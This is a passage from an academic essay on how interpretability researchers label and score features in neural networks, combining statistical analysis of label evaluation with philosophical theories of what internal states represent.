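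The examples used to score a label usually come from the same corpus as those used to write it. Cunningham and colleagues took one 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. For each feature, GPT-4 wrote a label from five of the 20 fragments that activated the feature most strongly. GPT-3.5 then used the label to predict the feature's activations on another five strongly activating fragments and five random ones, all from the same 50,000 lines.

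Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, advise researchers to keep the examples used for scoring separate from those used for labelling. This guards against labels that fit only a few passages. But if a team splits a recipe collection in half, both halves consist of recipes, and a label that works only for recipes will still pass. Few researchers have tested labels on a different kind of text, as Jiang and colleagues did with labels from chatbot conversations.

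### A perfect label that covers 5%

Suppose a unit responds to any text in quotation marks. Corpus A consists of 10,000 entries from a museum catalogue, which uses quotation marks only for titles. The unit is active on the 200 entries that contain a quoted title and on no others, so the label "quoted titles" matches its activity perfectly in this corpus. Corpus B consists of 10,000 passages from novels, and the unit is active on 300 of them. Of these, 15 contain a quoted title and the other 285 contain dialogue, so the label covers only 5% of the passages that activate the unit.

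A label can be wrong about an input in two ways. An omission is an input that activates the unit but doesn't fit the label, such as the dialogue. Omissions reduce the label's coverage, the share of activating inputs that fit it. A false alarm is an input that fits the label but doesn't activate the unit. False alarms reduce the label's hit rate, the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit.

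Papers usually call these two shares "precision" and "recall", but they differ on which is which. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction about the unit, so their "recall" is coverage. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025), a later paper by the same three researchers, treats the unit as a detector of the concept, so its "recall" is the hit rate.

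| | Corpus A (catalogue) | Corpus B (novels) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Inputs that activate the unit | 200 | 300 |
| Activating inputs with a quoted title | 200 | 15 |
| Quoted titles that leave the unit inactive | 0 | 0 |
| Coverage | 100% | 5% |
| Hit rate | 100% | 100% |
| Inputs on which label and unit agree | 100% | 97.15% |

A detection test on corpus B would reveal the problem. With 50 activating and 50 inactive passages, the label would correctly classify all the inactive ones but, on average, only 2.5 of the activating ones. Its accuracy would be 52.5%, barely better than guessing.

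Pooling the two corpora would make the failure harder to notice. The label fits 215 of the 500 activating inputs, so its accuracy on a balanced detection test would be 71.5%, close to the median of 74% that Paulo and colleagues found for trained features.

### A bound on sampling error

Yan and colleagues treat labelling as a search. They start with a unit $f$, a set $C$ of candidate concepts and a labelling dataset $D$. Each concept is a function $c(x)$ that gives the probability that input $x$ shows the concept. The label is the concept that best matches the unit on the dataset:

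$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C}\; \widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f, c; D).$$

The similarity between part of a network and a concept can be measured by accuracy, AUROC, correlation or another metric. Yan and colleagues describe labelling as machine learning in reverse, because it starts with part of a network and searches for a matching concept, while ordinary training starts with a concept, such as "cat", and searches for a matching network. They can therefore use standard results about how far performance on a sample may differ from performance on the distribution it was drawn from.

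The simplest case is accuracy, the share of inputs on which label and unit agree, with both rounded to 0 or 1. Let $\hat{s}$ be a label's accuracy on $n$ independently drawn inputs and $s$ its accuracy on the whole source. For a single label fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$P\big(|\hat{s} - s| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

But the labeller picks the best of $|C|$ candidates, and the winner may have been lucky. To allow for this, the proof limits the chance of a large error to $\delta/|C|$ for each candidate, so the chance that any of them has a large error is at most $\delta$. Setting $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} = \delta/|C|$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

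$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 candidate concepts, 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the bound is $\sqrt{\ln(40{,}000)/20{,}000} \approx 0.023$. Every candidate's accuracy on the sample is then within 0.023 of its accuracy on the source, so the chosen label is at most 0.046 (twice the bound) less accurate on the source than the best candidate.

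The number of candidates has little effect because it enters the bound through a logarithm. If a label could be any sequence of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be $10^{80}$ candidates, but the bound would rise only to 0.097. Testing one finished label on 10,000 held-out inputs removes the effect of having chosen a label that scored well by chance. There is then only one candidate, and the bound falls to 0.014.

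When a unit is rarely active, even a small error in accuracy can represent a large share of its activations. "Quoted titles" is 97.15% accurate in corpus B even though it misses 95% of the activations, because the label and the unit agree on all the passages without quotation marks. Coverage is more informative, but it is measured only on activating inputs. Corpus A has 200 of these, so with 1,000 candidate labels the bound on the error in coverage is 0.163.

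Estimating AUROC also takes many examples when the concept is rare. If a share $\rho$ of the inputs shows the concept, $\rho(1-\rho)n$ replaces $n$ in the bound. For a concept found in one input in a thousand, 10,000 inputs give a bound of 0.73, which is almost useless for a score between 0 and 1. In simulations with a concept this rare, Yan and colleagues found AUROC estimates much less accurate than coverage estimates.

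The theorem also assumes that the labelling inputs are independent draws from one distribution, and $s$ is the label's performance on that same distribution. Someone who labels on corpus A and uses the label on corpus B needs to know how far the score $\hat{s}_A$ may be from $s_B$:

$$|\hat{s}_A - s_B| \;\le\; |\hat{s}_A - s_A| + |s_A - s_B|.$$

The bound limits the first term on the right, which shrinks as the sample grows. The last term, the difference between the two sources, doesn't depend on sample size. In the example, coverage fell by 0.95 between the corpora, almost six times the 0.163 allowed for sampling error, and even ten million catalogue entries would not have prepared the labeller any better for dialogue.

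### One dataset resampled a hundred times

Yan and colleagues also ask whether a unit would receive the same label from a different labelling dataset. To estimate this, they use the bootstrap, a standard statistical method. They build a new dataset of the original size by drawing inputs at random from the labelling dataset and putting each one back after drawing it, so some inputs appear several times and others not at all. They repeat this 100 times, label the unit on each new dataset, and count how often it receives each label.

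Labels can be unstable even under this mild variation. Network Dissection's most frequent label for a neuron came up in 79.2% of runs on average for the image classifier ResNet-50, but in only 27.8% for another classifier, ConvNeXt-Base. A researcher who published one label for each ConvNeXt-Base neuron would often have published a different one if a few images had changed. The bootstrap is a good way to detect this instability.

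A stable label is harder to interpret, because all 100 datasets are drawn from the same original dataset. Every resample of corpus A would consist of catalogue entries, so "quoted titles" would fit each resample perfectly. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested stability across datasets more directly by comparing labels from two different collections.

The method can also produce a set of likely labels instead of a single one, with a guaranteed minimum probability that the set contains the right label. The guarantee requires the right label to be among the candidates and to match the unit better than any other candidate by some margin $\Delta$. For accuracy, the chance that a single labelling run picks the wrong label is then at most

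$$p = 2|C|\,e^{-n\Delta^2/2}.$$

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 inputs and a margin of 0.05, $p$ is about 0.007. With a margin of 0.03, the formula gives a number above 1, so it provides no guarantee. In corpus A, "quoted titles" and "text in quotation marks" fit exactly the same entries (perfect aliasing), so the margin is zero and the guarantee doesn't apply.

Another problem with the guarantee is that its proof treats the bootstrap runs as independent trials, each with its own small chance of error. But all 100 runs use the same original dataset, so an unusual dataset can cause errors in all of them at once.

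### Problems with relying on the strongest activations

According to Oikarinen and colleagues, perhaps the most common way to evaluate a label is to show people the inputs that most strongly activate the unit and ask whether the label describes them. This measures coverage of only the strongest activations, and it can't detect false alarms because people see no inputs on which the unit is inactive. If a neuron responds to dogs and cats, "animals" will pass this test as easily as "pets".

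To test which scores can detect such mistakes, Oikarinen and colleagues took units with known concepts and deliberately damaged their labels. In the missing labels test, they removed the concept from a random half of the inputs that showed it, which makes the label too narrow. In the extra labels test, they assigned the concept to random inputs until twice as many had it, which makes the label too broad. A useful score should fall in both cases. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units.

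Only five of the 18 scores clearly passed, including correlation over randomly sampled inputs, intersection over union, and the F1 score, which combines coverage and hit rate. Coverage by itself failed the extra labels test because it never fell, as expected. Correlation also failed that test when half of the examples came from the unit's strongest activations and half were random, as in the protocol Cunningham and colleagues followed. It fell for 60% of units, compared with nearly 100% when all the examples were random.

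Tests with equal numbers of activating and inactive entries make false alarms look rarer than they are. Suppose corpus A has 200 entries that activate the unit and 9,800 that don't, and a label fits all 200 activating entries and 200 of the inactive ones. Half of the label's predictions are wrong. But a detection test with 50 activating and 50 inactive entries would include, on average, only one of the false alarms, so the label would be about 99% accurate on the test. Its intersection over union on the whole corpus would be 0.5, compared with 1 for a perfect label.

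Cunningham and colleagues were aware that the mixture makes labels look too good, so they repeated their scoring with random fragments only. The scores were much lower, although autoencoder features still did better than the alternatives they tested, such as individual neurons and random directions. But they scored each feature on only 640 tokens, and a random sample that small will rarely contain a strong activation of a rare feature, which can make labels look too bad. A much larger random sample would avoid both problems but require more computation.

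The strongest activations may not be typical of the rest. Cunningham and colleagues found a dimension of one model's activations where apostrophes accounted for a large share of the highest values but very few of the middle and low ones. In contrast, one of their autoencoder features responded mainly to apostrophes across most of its range, with other punctuation at the lower end. A labeller who saw only the top examples might have called both of them apostrophe detectors.

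In 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues tested the labels that OpenAI's method had produced for neurons in a language model. Labels with very high scores on the mixture of strong and random examples had relatively low F1 scores. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the gap to the mixture, which contains far more strong activations than ordinary text does.

### Sentences written from a label

Another way to test a label is to write new text that fits it and see whether the feature activates. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with labels from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels and activating examples for many autoencoders. A language model read each label and wrote ten sentences that should strongly activate the feature. A sentence counted as a success if it raised the feature's activation above half of the highest value Neuronpedia had recorded for it.

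They tested 300 features in each of two layers of Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-8B. With Neuronpedia's default labels, between 16% and 38% of the sentences succeeded, depending on the layer. Labels written by stronger language models did better, with success rates from 19% to 56%.

Some plausible labels failed because they were too broad. One feature responded to Dart, a programming language, but its default label described web development and programming instructions in general. The feature did not activate on a sentence the language model wrote about buttons in an HTML page. Another feature responded to film titles containing the word "Hates". GPT-5 had labelled it as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but it did not activate on a sentence about an analyst who "checks" and "signs" a report.

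The threshold of half the highest recorded activation is strict, and a sentence could activate the feature without reaching it. He et al. also used an easier test, with five texts that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. A label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five texts than on the other five. The default labels passed for between 38% and 70% of features, so many failed even on a test that doesn't use the threshold.

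These tests detect when a label covers text that doesn't activate the unit, but not when it leaves out text that does. In the example of the two corpora, every sentence with a quoted title would activate the unit, so "quoted titles" would get a perfect score even though it covers only 5% of the activations in novels. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests based on generated inputs favour labels that are too specific. This matters for He and colleagues' system, which learns to write labels based on which ones lead to strong activations. Choosing from a larger pool of candidate labels improved the success rate of the generated sentences, but made the labels worse at describing how the feature affects the model's output. The researchers suspect that the labels had become too narrow.

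People can also look for omissions by reading the activating examples. Kim and colleagues asked three experts to diagnose the labels of 16,384 features in Gemma-2-9B. The category "missed context" covers labels that omit a shared topic or tone. The totals for the three experts were 731, 243 and 590, or between 1.5% and 4.5% of the features. Each expert put only two or three features in this category by hand, and a classifier trained on that expert's decisions assigned the rest. Kim and colleagues consider the distinctions between finer categories like this one unreliable, so the totals are at best a rough indication.

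Their results are more informative about relying on scores alone. They applied score-based rules, without any human judgment, to 233 features that at least one expert had examined. The rules recognised only 10% of the features whose activating examples had no coherent pattern, and classified 58% of those features as well explained. The experts recognised between 67% and 87% of the same features. This comparison depends on reference answers that one of the researchers settled with help from a language model.

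Reading the examples can't show whether the unit's activation depends on a context they all share. An expert could add "in recipes" to the "spicy food" label, but only testing the unit on mentions of spicy food outside recipes would show whether that restriction is correct.

### High scores for networks that have learned nothing

If a high label score showed that a network had learned a concept, labels for an untrained network should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also published the weights from before training. Paulo and colleagues had found that labels for an autoencoder with random weights scored little better than chance. Heap, Lawson and colleagues instead trained their autoencoders as usual, but on language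 models with random weights.

Heap and colleagues used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They included the versions from before training and two kinds of random model, made by replacing the trained weights with noise of the same mean and variance. One kind also had its embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, replaced with noise, while the other kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared.

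Heap and colleagues trained an autoencoder on 100 million tokens of web text for each layer they studied, then labelled and scored 100 features from each. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. The match was less close in small models such as Pythia-70M, where Heap and colleagues describe the scores for random weights as relatively low. An earlier study of single-layer models had also found that label scores clearly separated trained from random weights.

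The scores were not a good guide to autoencoder quality either. On Pythia-1B, much smaller autoencoders reconstructed the activations clearly worse than standard ones, but their labels scored about as well.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the trained model from the random ones. For each feature, they took its strongest examples and worked out what share $p_v$ of the total activation fell on each distinct token $v$. The token entropy is

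$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

It is zero if the feature responds to a single token, and it rises as the activation spreads over more tokens.

| Network | Label scores | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | High | Rises in later layers |
| Random weights | Similar in larger models | Usually lower, with no such rise |
| Trained weights, new random vector for every token | Near chance | High throughout |

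Entropy alone does not measure how meaningful a feature is, since it was high in the control, where the features made the least sense. Entropy and label scores are more informative together. In random networks, features that responded to many different tokens generally had labels that scored badly. In the trained network, some features that responded to many tokens still had accurate labels, as one would expect of a feature for a topic or an idea.

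The control also helps explain why random networks get good scores. A word such as "trainers" normally enters a network as the same vector each time. Random layers transform that vector but keep it distinct from those of other words, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "trainers". In the control, each appearance of the word has a different vector, so the autoencoder loses this regularity and the scores fall to chance.

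One feature from an untrained network responded to "trainers". Its strongest examples included the staff of a tennis club, simulators for practising tasks, and running shoes, but the labelling model began its label with nouns for people who train others. The network had never learned what a trainer is, so the idea of a coach came from the labelling model and the example passages. If the labelling data had been pages from a shoe shop, the model might well have labelled the same feature "footwear".

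Heap and colleagues themselves suggest a reply to this. A random network preserves the structure of its input and may even amplify it, so an accurate label for one of its features could correctly describe a simple computation. In their small-scale experiments, random layers tended to make data easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct from a few active features, even when the data initially had no such structure.

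The reply works as a defence of claims about what activates a feature, because a feature can respond to "papers" whether or not it represents anything. But accepting the reply also means accepting that the score can't show whether training produced the feature. A researcher who wants to know what a model has learned needs to compare it with a model that has random weights, or test what the feature does in later layers.

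In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model, Gemma-2-2B, but made parts of the autoencoder random. In the version with the best scores, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. This version's labels averaged 0.88 accuracy in a detection test with 50 activating and 50 inactive passages, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. Some of the labels were abstract, such as expressions about future events and deadlines.

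This is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it seems. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets training determine up to 36% of a direction's squared length. More importantly, the encoder alone determines when a feature is active, and its training was unrestricted in this version, so it isn't surprising that the scores stayed high.

The more relevant comparison is the version with a frozen random encoder, in which training could adjust only the decoder and each feature's activation threshold. The scores were much lower, but about 30% of the features still scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. As with the random directions in BERT, the labels must describe text that the trained model happens to place far along a random direction.

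## Which environment fixes what a unit represents

Even a perfect label score supports only the activation claim. To judge the representation claim, a researcher also needs an account of what makes a unit represent one thing rather than another. Philosophers have proposed several such accounts, which Chalmers discusses under the name psychosemantics. Most of them hold that content depends partly on an environment, but they disagree about which one. For a unit in a language model, the environment might be the text the model is currently processing, the training environment that shaped its weights, the tasks people give the model, or the community whose words it learned.

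Many of these theories explain what a state represents in terms of information, use, or both. On the first idea, a neuron represents edges because edges make it fire. On the second, a state represents whatever it leads the system to act on. Chalmers points out that interpretability researchers already rely on both ideas. They rely on information when they label a feature from its activating examples, and on use when they amplify the feature to see what the model talks about. Few philosophers now think either idea is enough alone. Correlation works better for perception than for abstract ideas such as democracy, and use is often compatible with several contents.

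### What reliably causes the state

According to the simplest causal theory, a state means whatever reliably causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces recent versions to Dennis Stampe, who asked in 1977 what makes a photograph a picture of Judy and not of her identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks like both twins, but it is a picture of Judy because she was in front of the camera. On this theory, a unit that cats reliably activate would represent cats.

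A state can have causes that it doesn't seem to mean. For example, a patch of brain that responds to horses might also respond to a cow on a dark night. If a state means whatever causes it, this one means "horse or cow on a dark night", so its response to the cow is not a mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

The same problem arises for any unit. Suppose a unit counts as active when $f(x) > \theta$. Let $E$ be the set of inputs that activate it and $C$ the set of inputs that fit its label. The unit is active by mistake on any input in $E$ but not in $C$. If the unit means whatever activates it, then $C = E$, and such mistakes are impossible. To allow for mistakes, a theory must justify defining $C$ differently from $E$. A new kind of trial could separate the two labels in the ally and rival game, but no further trial can settle how to define $C$, because even a complete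 record of the unit's activity gives only $E$.

*Making AI Intelligible*, a book by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, describes a network that blinks a light when it receives a photograph of a stop sign. Training ensures only that the network responds to some property S that most of the stop-sign photographs had and most of the others lacked. S may be too complicated to put into words, and another network trained on the same photographs may respond to a different property. A few bits of coloured tape on a sign can stop such a network from responding, although any driver would still recognise the sign. Failing to respond is an error if the network detects stop signs, but not if it detects S and the tape removed S.

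One way to separate errors from content is to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions. In good light, horses cause the state and cows don't, so it means "horse". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several difficulties with this. The horse causes the state by way of an image on the retina, so even in good light the state could mean the image. It could also mean "horse in good light". And even if it means "horse" in good light, it isn't obvious why it should mean the same in the dark.

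That last difficulty affects any label that people use on new kinds of text. Someone would also have to decide what text is normal for a language model. If recipes are the norm, the "spicy food" unit makes errors on text from the neurology clinic, but if web text is the norm, the unit makes no errors there and the label is wrong.

Fodor's own solution was that errors depend on correct responses, and not the other way round. If horses stopped causing the "horse" state, cows would stop causing it too, but horses would still cause it even if cows stopped. Philosophers have not agreed on this or any other solution.

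### What evolution or training selected it for

A frog will snap at a fly or at a small pellet moved past it. In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's eye that respond to small dark moving objects, which include both. On a simple causal theory, the activity of these cells means "fly or pellet".

Teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan and others developed, holds instead that a state represents what it has the function of responding to. In animals, natural selection determines that function. The frog's ancestors survived because these cells helped them catch flies, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error.

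The relevant environment is the one where the frog's ancestors lived, and it leaves some ambiguity. Almost every small dark moving thing near them was food, so selection for catching food was also selection for snapping at small dark moving things. Millikan takes the content to be food, while Karen Neander takes it to be something small, dark and moving, in which case the frog doesn't misrepresent the pellet.

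In a neural network, training plays the part of selection. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure changes every weight $w$ by a small step. In the simplest version,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $L$ measures the error of the predictions and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. A unit's function would then be whatever its activity contributed to better predictions, and its content would depend on the training environment. The labelling data would have no effect on it.

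This is not biological selection, because no population of networks competes to reproduce. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) suggest in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the designers' choices may count as selection, as they do for other artefacts, but that learning may be enough without selection.

In Nicholas Shea's theory, functions can come from learning as well as evolution. Landau and Keren explain it with Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, an exact copy of a human being, created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Evolution did not select any of Swampman's states, so on the classical theory they represent nothing, although he behaves like anyone else. Shea agrees that they have no settled content at first, but he thinks they can acquire it once Swampman has learned from feedback and some of them reliably guide successful behaviour.

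An untrained network resembles Swampman in his first moments. In one such network, Heap and colleagues found a feature that responded to the word "trainers". Its activity followed a pattern, but without training the network's states had no function, so on Shea's account the feature represented nothing. Teleosemantics can therefore distinguish trained networks from random ones, which the label scores could not do.

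Function also depends on what the rest of the system does with a state. Landau and Keren think mechanistic interpretability can help identify content because it can trace which components use which states. A direction that a probe can read but later layers don't use would have no function, however accurate the probe. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) adds that teleosemantics explains what a state represents in a system already organised to use representations, but not how that organisation first arises. A researcher can't assume that every trained network is organised this way.

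The functions that language models acquire are less clear. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and that success at this depends only on the text. A unit that helped only with prediction might have no function that concerns peppers or nerves. But many developers train their models further on human feedback. People rank several replies to the same prompt, partly by whether they are true, and a second model learns to predict the rankings and supplies the rewards. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that, because truth depends on the world, this training gives the language model the function of making true statements, and that a false statement is a misrepresentation.

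The weakness of this argument is that raters can only reward what they believe. If they accept a false reply, they reward the model for it, so the feedback also fits the function of saying what raters believe. The two functions would produce different replies only where raters are wrong, and there the training rewards what raters believe over what is true.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can create a temporary function. If a prompt lists colour words with their numerical codes, a model can learn the mapping without any change to its weights, and its next answer is right or wrong according to those examples. The environment that fixes a state's content could then be as small as a single prompt.

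### One circuit behind two corneas

A circuit's surroundings may also determine which computation it performs, regardless of what it represents. The philosopher Andrew Richmond illustrates this in *Computational Externalism* with an invented visual network. Cell A responds to violet light near 400 nanometres, and cell B to infrared light near 900 nanometres. A excites an output cell and B inhibits it. The output cell adds the two signals and fires if the total is above zero.

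At first, the animal's cornea blocks all infrared light, so B is never active. The output cell seems to compute $f(A)$, where $f$ is the threshold function. Then the animal evolves a cornea that lets infrared through, and the output cell seems to compute $f(A/2 - B)$, although the connections and their strengths have not changed. The table shows the total signal that reaches the output cell for some made-up light levels.

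| Violet light | Infrared light | Total with the old cornea | Total with the new cornea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 (fires) | 0.5 (fires) |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 (fires) | 0.3 (fires) |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 (fires) | −0.3 (silent) |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 (silent) | −0.8 (silent) |

With the old cornea, the total is $A/2$, which is positive exactly when $A$ is, so "violet light" is a correct label for the output cell. With the new cornea, the cell fires only when $A > 2B$, so a correct label would be "violet light more than twice as strong as the infrared".

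One could reply that the circuit computed $f(A/2 - B)$ all along, and that the old cornea only kept $B$ at zero. Richmond doesn't claim that the invented network disproves this. He argues that a description of a computation leaves out most of a system's physical detail, and someone has to decide what to include. Behind the old cornea, $B$ was connected to the output cell but never affected it, so he finds it plausible to leave $B$ out. He doubts that anyone can explain without mentioning the animal's surroundings why this change to the cornea brings $B$ into the computation when most changes would not.

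His real-world example is colour vision. Male squirrel monkeys have only two types of cone, the light-sensitive cells used for colour vision. In 2009, Mancuso and colleagues injected adult males with a virus that carried the gene for a third light-sensitive pigment. Once enough cones were making the pigment, the monkeys could distinguish colours along a new dimension. Most researchers think this ability appeared too quickly for the circuits behind the cones to have rewired.

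Researchers nevertheless describe those circuits as performing new computations. On one account, some cells used to compare the cone at the centre of their field with the cones around it, which helps to detect shapes. With the new pigment, the same cells compute L − M, the difference between the signals of long-wavelength and medium-wavelength cones. On another account, cells that all used to compute M − S, where S is the signal of short-wavelength cones, now compute either M − (S + L) or L − (S + M), depending on which cone is at the centre.

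The monkeys did change internally by gaining a type of cone, but Richmond argues that this alone can't explain the new computations. A new cone might respond to almost the same light as an existing one and add nothing. Many women have four or five types of cone, but apparently no extra dimensions of colour vision. The monkeys gained an ability to tell lights apart, and describing that ability requires mentioning the lights.

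The case is suggestive but not decisive. Richmond accepts that the evidence against rewiring is inconclusive. An internalist could also say that the circuits still subtract the surrounding cones' signals from the central one's, and that only the signals have changed. Because the monkeys changed internally, they are also not like Putnam's duplicates. Richmond avoids this problem by counting a view as externalist if the environment helps determine the computation, whether or not exact duplicates could ever differ.

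That definition covers two positions. Under narrow externalism, only the current environment determines what a unit represents, while under broad externalism every other environment of scientific interest does too. Suppose the animal with the new cornea spends a day somewhere without infrared light. On the narrow view, its output cell computes $f(A)$ that day, but on the broad view it still computes $f(A/2 - B)$. Richmond finds the broad view more plausible because neuroscientists want a single theory that predicts responses to any stimulus, rather than a new one for each setting.

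If Richmond is right, experimenters need a better reason for choosing a stimulus than that it activates the system. Researchers can now stimulate a single cone with light, and some have used the results to infer what the retina computes. But the eye's optics blur incoming light, so no natural scene stimulates one cone alone. Richmond accepts that the method reveals how the cells are connected, but he thinks inferring what they compute also requires knowledge of the environment.

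He expects the same to hold for explainable AI, provided the field adopts a notion of computation like the one in neuroscience. Researchers would have to study a network's training data, its test data and the data it processes in use, because these help determine which parts of the network belong to its computation. This could explain why networks are hard to interpret even though every weight is available. It would also mean that examining a language model's vectors alone could not show that it uses a model of the world.

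Richmond does not settle which datasets count, but suggests that this may depend on where people want to explain the network's behaviour. If so, a hospital and a recipe website could both be right to describe the same unit differently.

Frances Egan defends the internalist answer that scientists can classify computations by their causal or formal structure, without referring to the surroundings. A circuit that represents edges in our world might represent shadows in another, but it would perform the same computation in both. On this view, the output cell computes $f(A/2 - B)$ regardless of what the cornea lets through.

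This approach suits neural networks because a network's weights define the same function in every environment. Richmond replies that Egan's argument is about how to classify a structure, whereas his is about what makes it the system's structure. The reply is stronger than it may seem, because the exact function is too complicated to serve as an explanation. Any useful description has to leave most of it out, and the environment is one basis for deciding what to omit.

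*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes another way to determine what a network's internal states represent. Researchers describe the network with a simpler causal model and infer a state's content from its role in that model. In one example, two internal variables together represent that two facial expressions are the same. But the example assumes that the inputs and the output already have content, and that content has to come from something other than the variables' role.

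### Tokens or things

It is especially hard to say what the inputs mean for language models, because the inputs are text. The label "spicy food" could refer to curries and chillies, or only to the words people use for them. Labellers rarely have to choose, since the words occur wherever the food is the topic. The food led someone to write the words, and the words activate the unit, so the ambiguity resembles the one between a horse and its image on the retina.

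In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue against the view that a system trained only on text can't refer to anything outside text. They imagine that Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano, reads a single sentence claiming that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. The proof was Gödel's. If Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel. Luke still refers to Peano because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not refer to anyone.

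A model's training text consists of words with the same kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think the important question is whether a model belongs to the linguistic community, not whether it has encountered what the words stand for. They don't claim to have settled this. A model's training data come from many communities, so what some of its words refer to might be indeterminate, though they think this is true of people too, to a lesser degree.

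Cappelen and Dever think that content depends on a system's history and social surroundings, just as a banknote's value depends on how people use it. They compare looking for content inside a network to looking for a banknote's value in its threads and atoms. They also think that existing externalist theories are modelled too closely on humans. They propose that a system can refer to an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a set of information the system received in training, even if the system has no intention to refer.

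Critics doubt that reference is so easy to inherit. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. That person got the name from the community but doesn't refer to the emperor, because they don't intend to use the name as others do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that Putnam also required speakers to have this intention.

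Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can be implicit, as it is in young children. They leave open whether a model can have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models can't have it, because their training concerns only the statistics of tokens.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also raise a problem for the idea of a dominant source. They say a model has only one vector for the name Muhammad, though millions of people have that name. If most of the training text about people called Muhammad concerned a famous boxer, the idea implies that the model would refer to the boxer even when telling another Muhammad his credit score.

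This objection works best against a name's initial vector. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that later layers replace each word's initial vector with one that reflects the surrounding text, so "bank" gets different vectors in passages about rivers and about finance. The same should apply to "Muhammad". Most of the units that researchers label are in these later layers, where mentions of the boxer and the bank customer may activate different units. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's more general objection, that most effects don't represent their causes, still stands.

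Even if a model's words refer, that isn't enough to make a label correct, because a label describes a unit inside the model. Grindrod argues that a model's output can be meaningful because it depends on an existing language, even if nothing inside the model has content of its own. "Peano" in a model's reply could then refer to Peano even if a feature that responds to the name represents nothing.

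Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the stronger claim that a model's internal states can be about the world. Most people have never come into contact with enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have learned about it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model that learns from human writing is causally connected to uranium in the same way. They don't think this connection is enough, because the model's states also need a function that involves the world. Their claim therefore depends on the argument about human feedback.

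### Adding the environment or leaving it out

Chalmers suggests two main ways to reconcile interpretability with externalism. One is to interpret a model using facts about its environment as well as its weights and activations. He sees this as difficult because it isn't obvious in advance how to specify the environment, and some of the facts may be unknown.

The first difficulty is serious because the theories above differ on which environment matters. A causal theorist would ask about the current sources of the model's inputs, a teleosemanticist about its training data and feedback, and Mandelkern and Linzen about the history of its words. The second difficulty is also practical, since outside researchers often don't know what data a company used to train its model.

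The other way is to settle for narrow content, which depends only on the model's internal states. A narrow label for the "spicy food" unit might mention only text, for example "words for burning sensations and for foods that cause them". Chalmers thinks narrow content may be enough for many purposes in interpretability. A narrow description can help predict what a model will write, but it is less useful for checking whether that writing is true, because truth depends on what the words refer to.

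He also mentions a compromise, in which interpreters use facts about the environment where they have them and narrower descriptions otherwise. Both the compromise and fully narrow labels still require varied labelling data, because a unit has a value for every possible text and a labeller can look at only some of those texts.

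## Whether externalism predicts the label failures

Labels based on one body of text often fail on another. Nobody seems to have argued directly that externalism predicts these failures, though its claim that what a state represents depends on its surroundings may suggest that it does.

*Making AI Intelligible* comes closest to deriving the label failures from externalism. Cappelen and Dever argue that much interpretability research rests on a mistaken picture of content, and that the content of AI systems is a matter of "environmental and sociological detail". But their main example is the output of a credit-scoring program, and they leave the content of internal states for later work. Williams and colleagues ask whether a vector's content depends on inputs, outputs, training examples or other representations, but don't choose among them. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language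 Models* (2026) discusses autoencoder features but defends holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. Any argument from externalism to the label failures therefore has to combine premises that these writers and others defend for different purposes.

### What each explanation predicts

According to the sampling explanation, a label is a guess about the whole function $f$ from its values on the labelling data. Two labels can agree on those data and disagree elsewhere, so a label may fail on test inputs outside the labelling data. The remedy is to add inputs on which the candidate labels disagree. Once someone knows $f$, the network's training history makes no further difference to the label.

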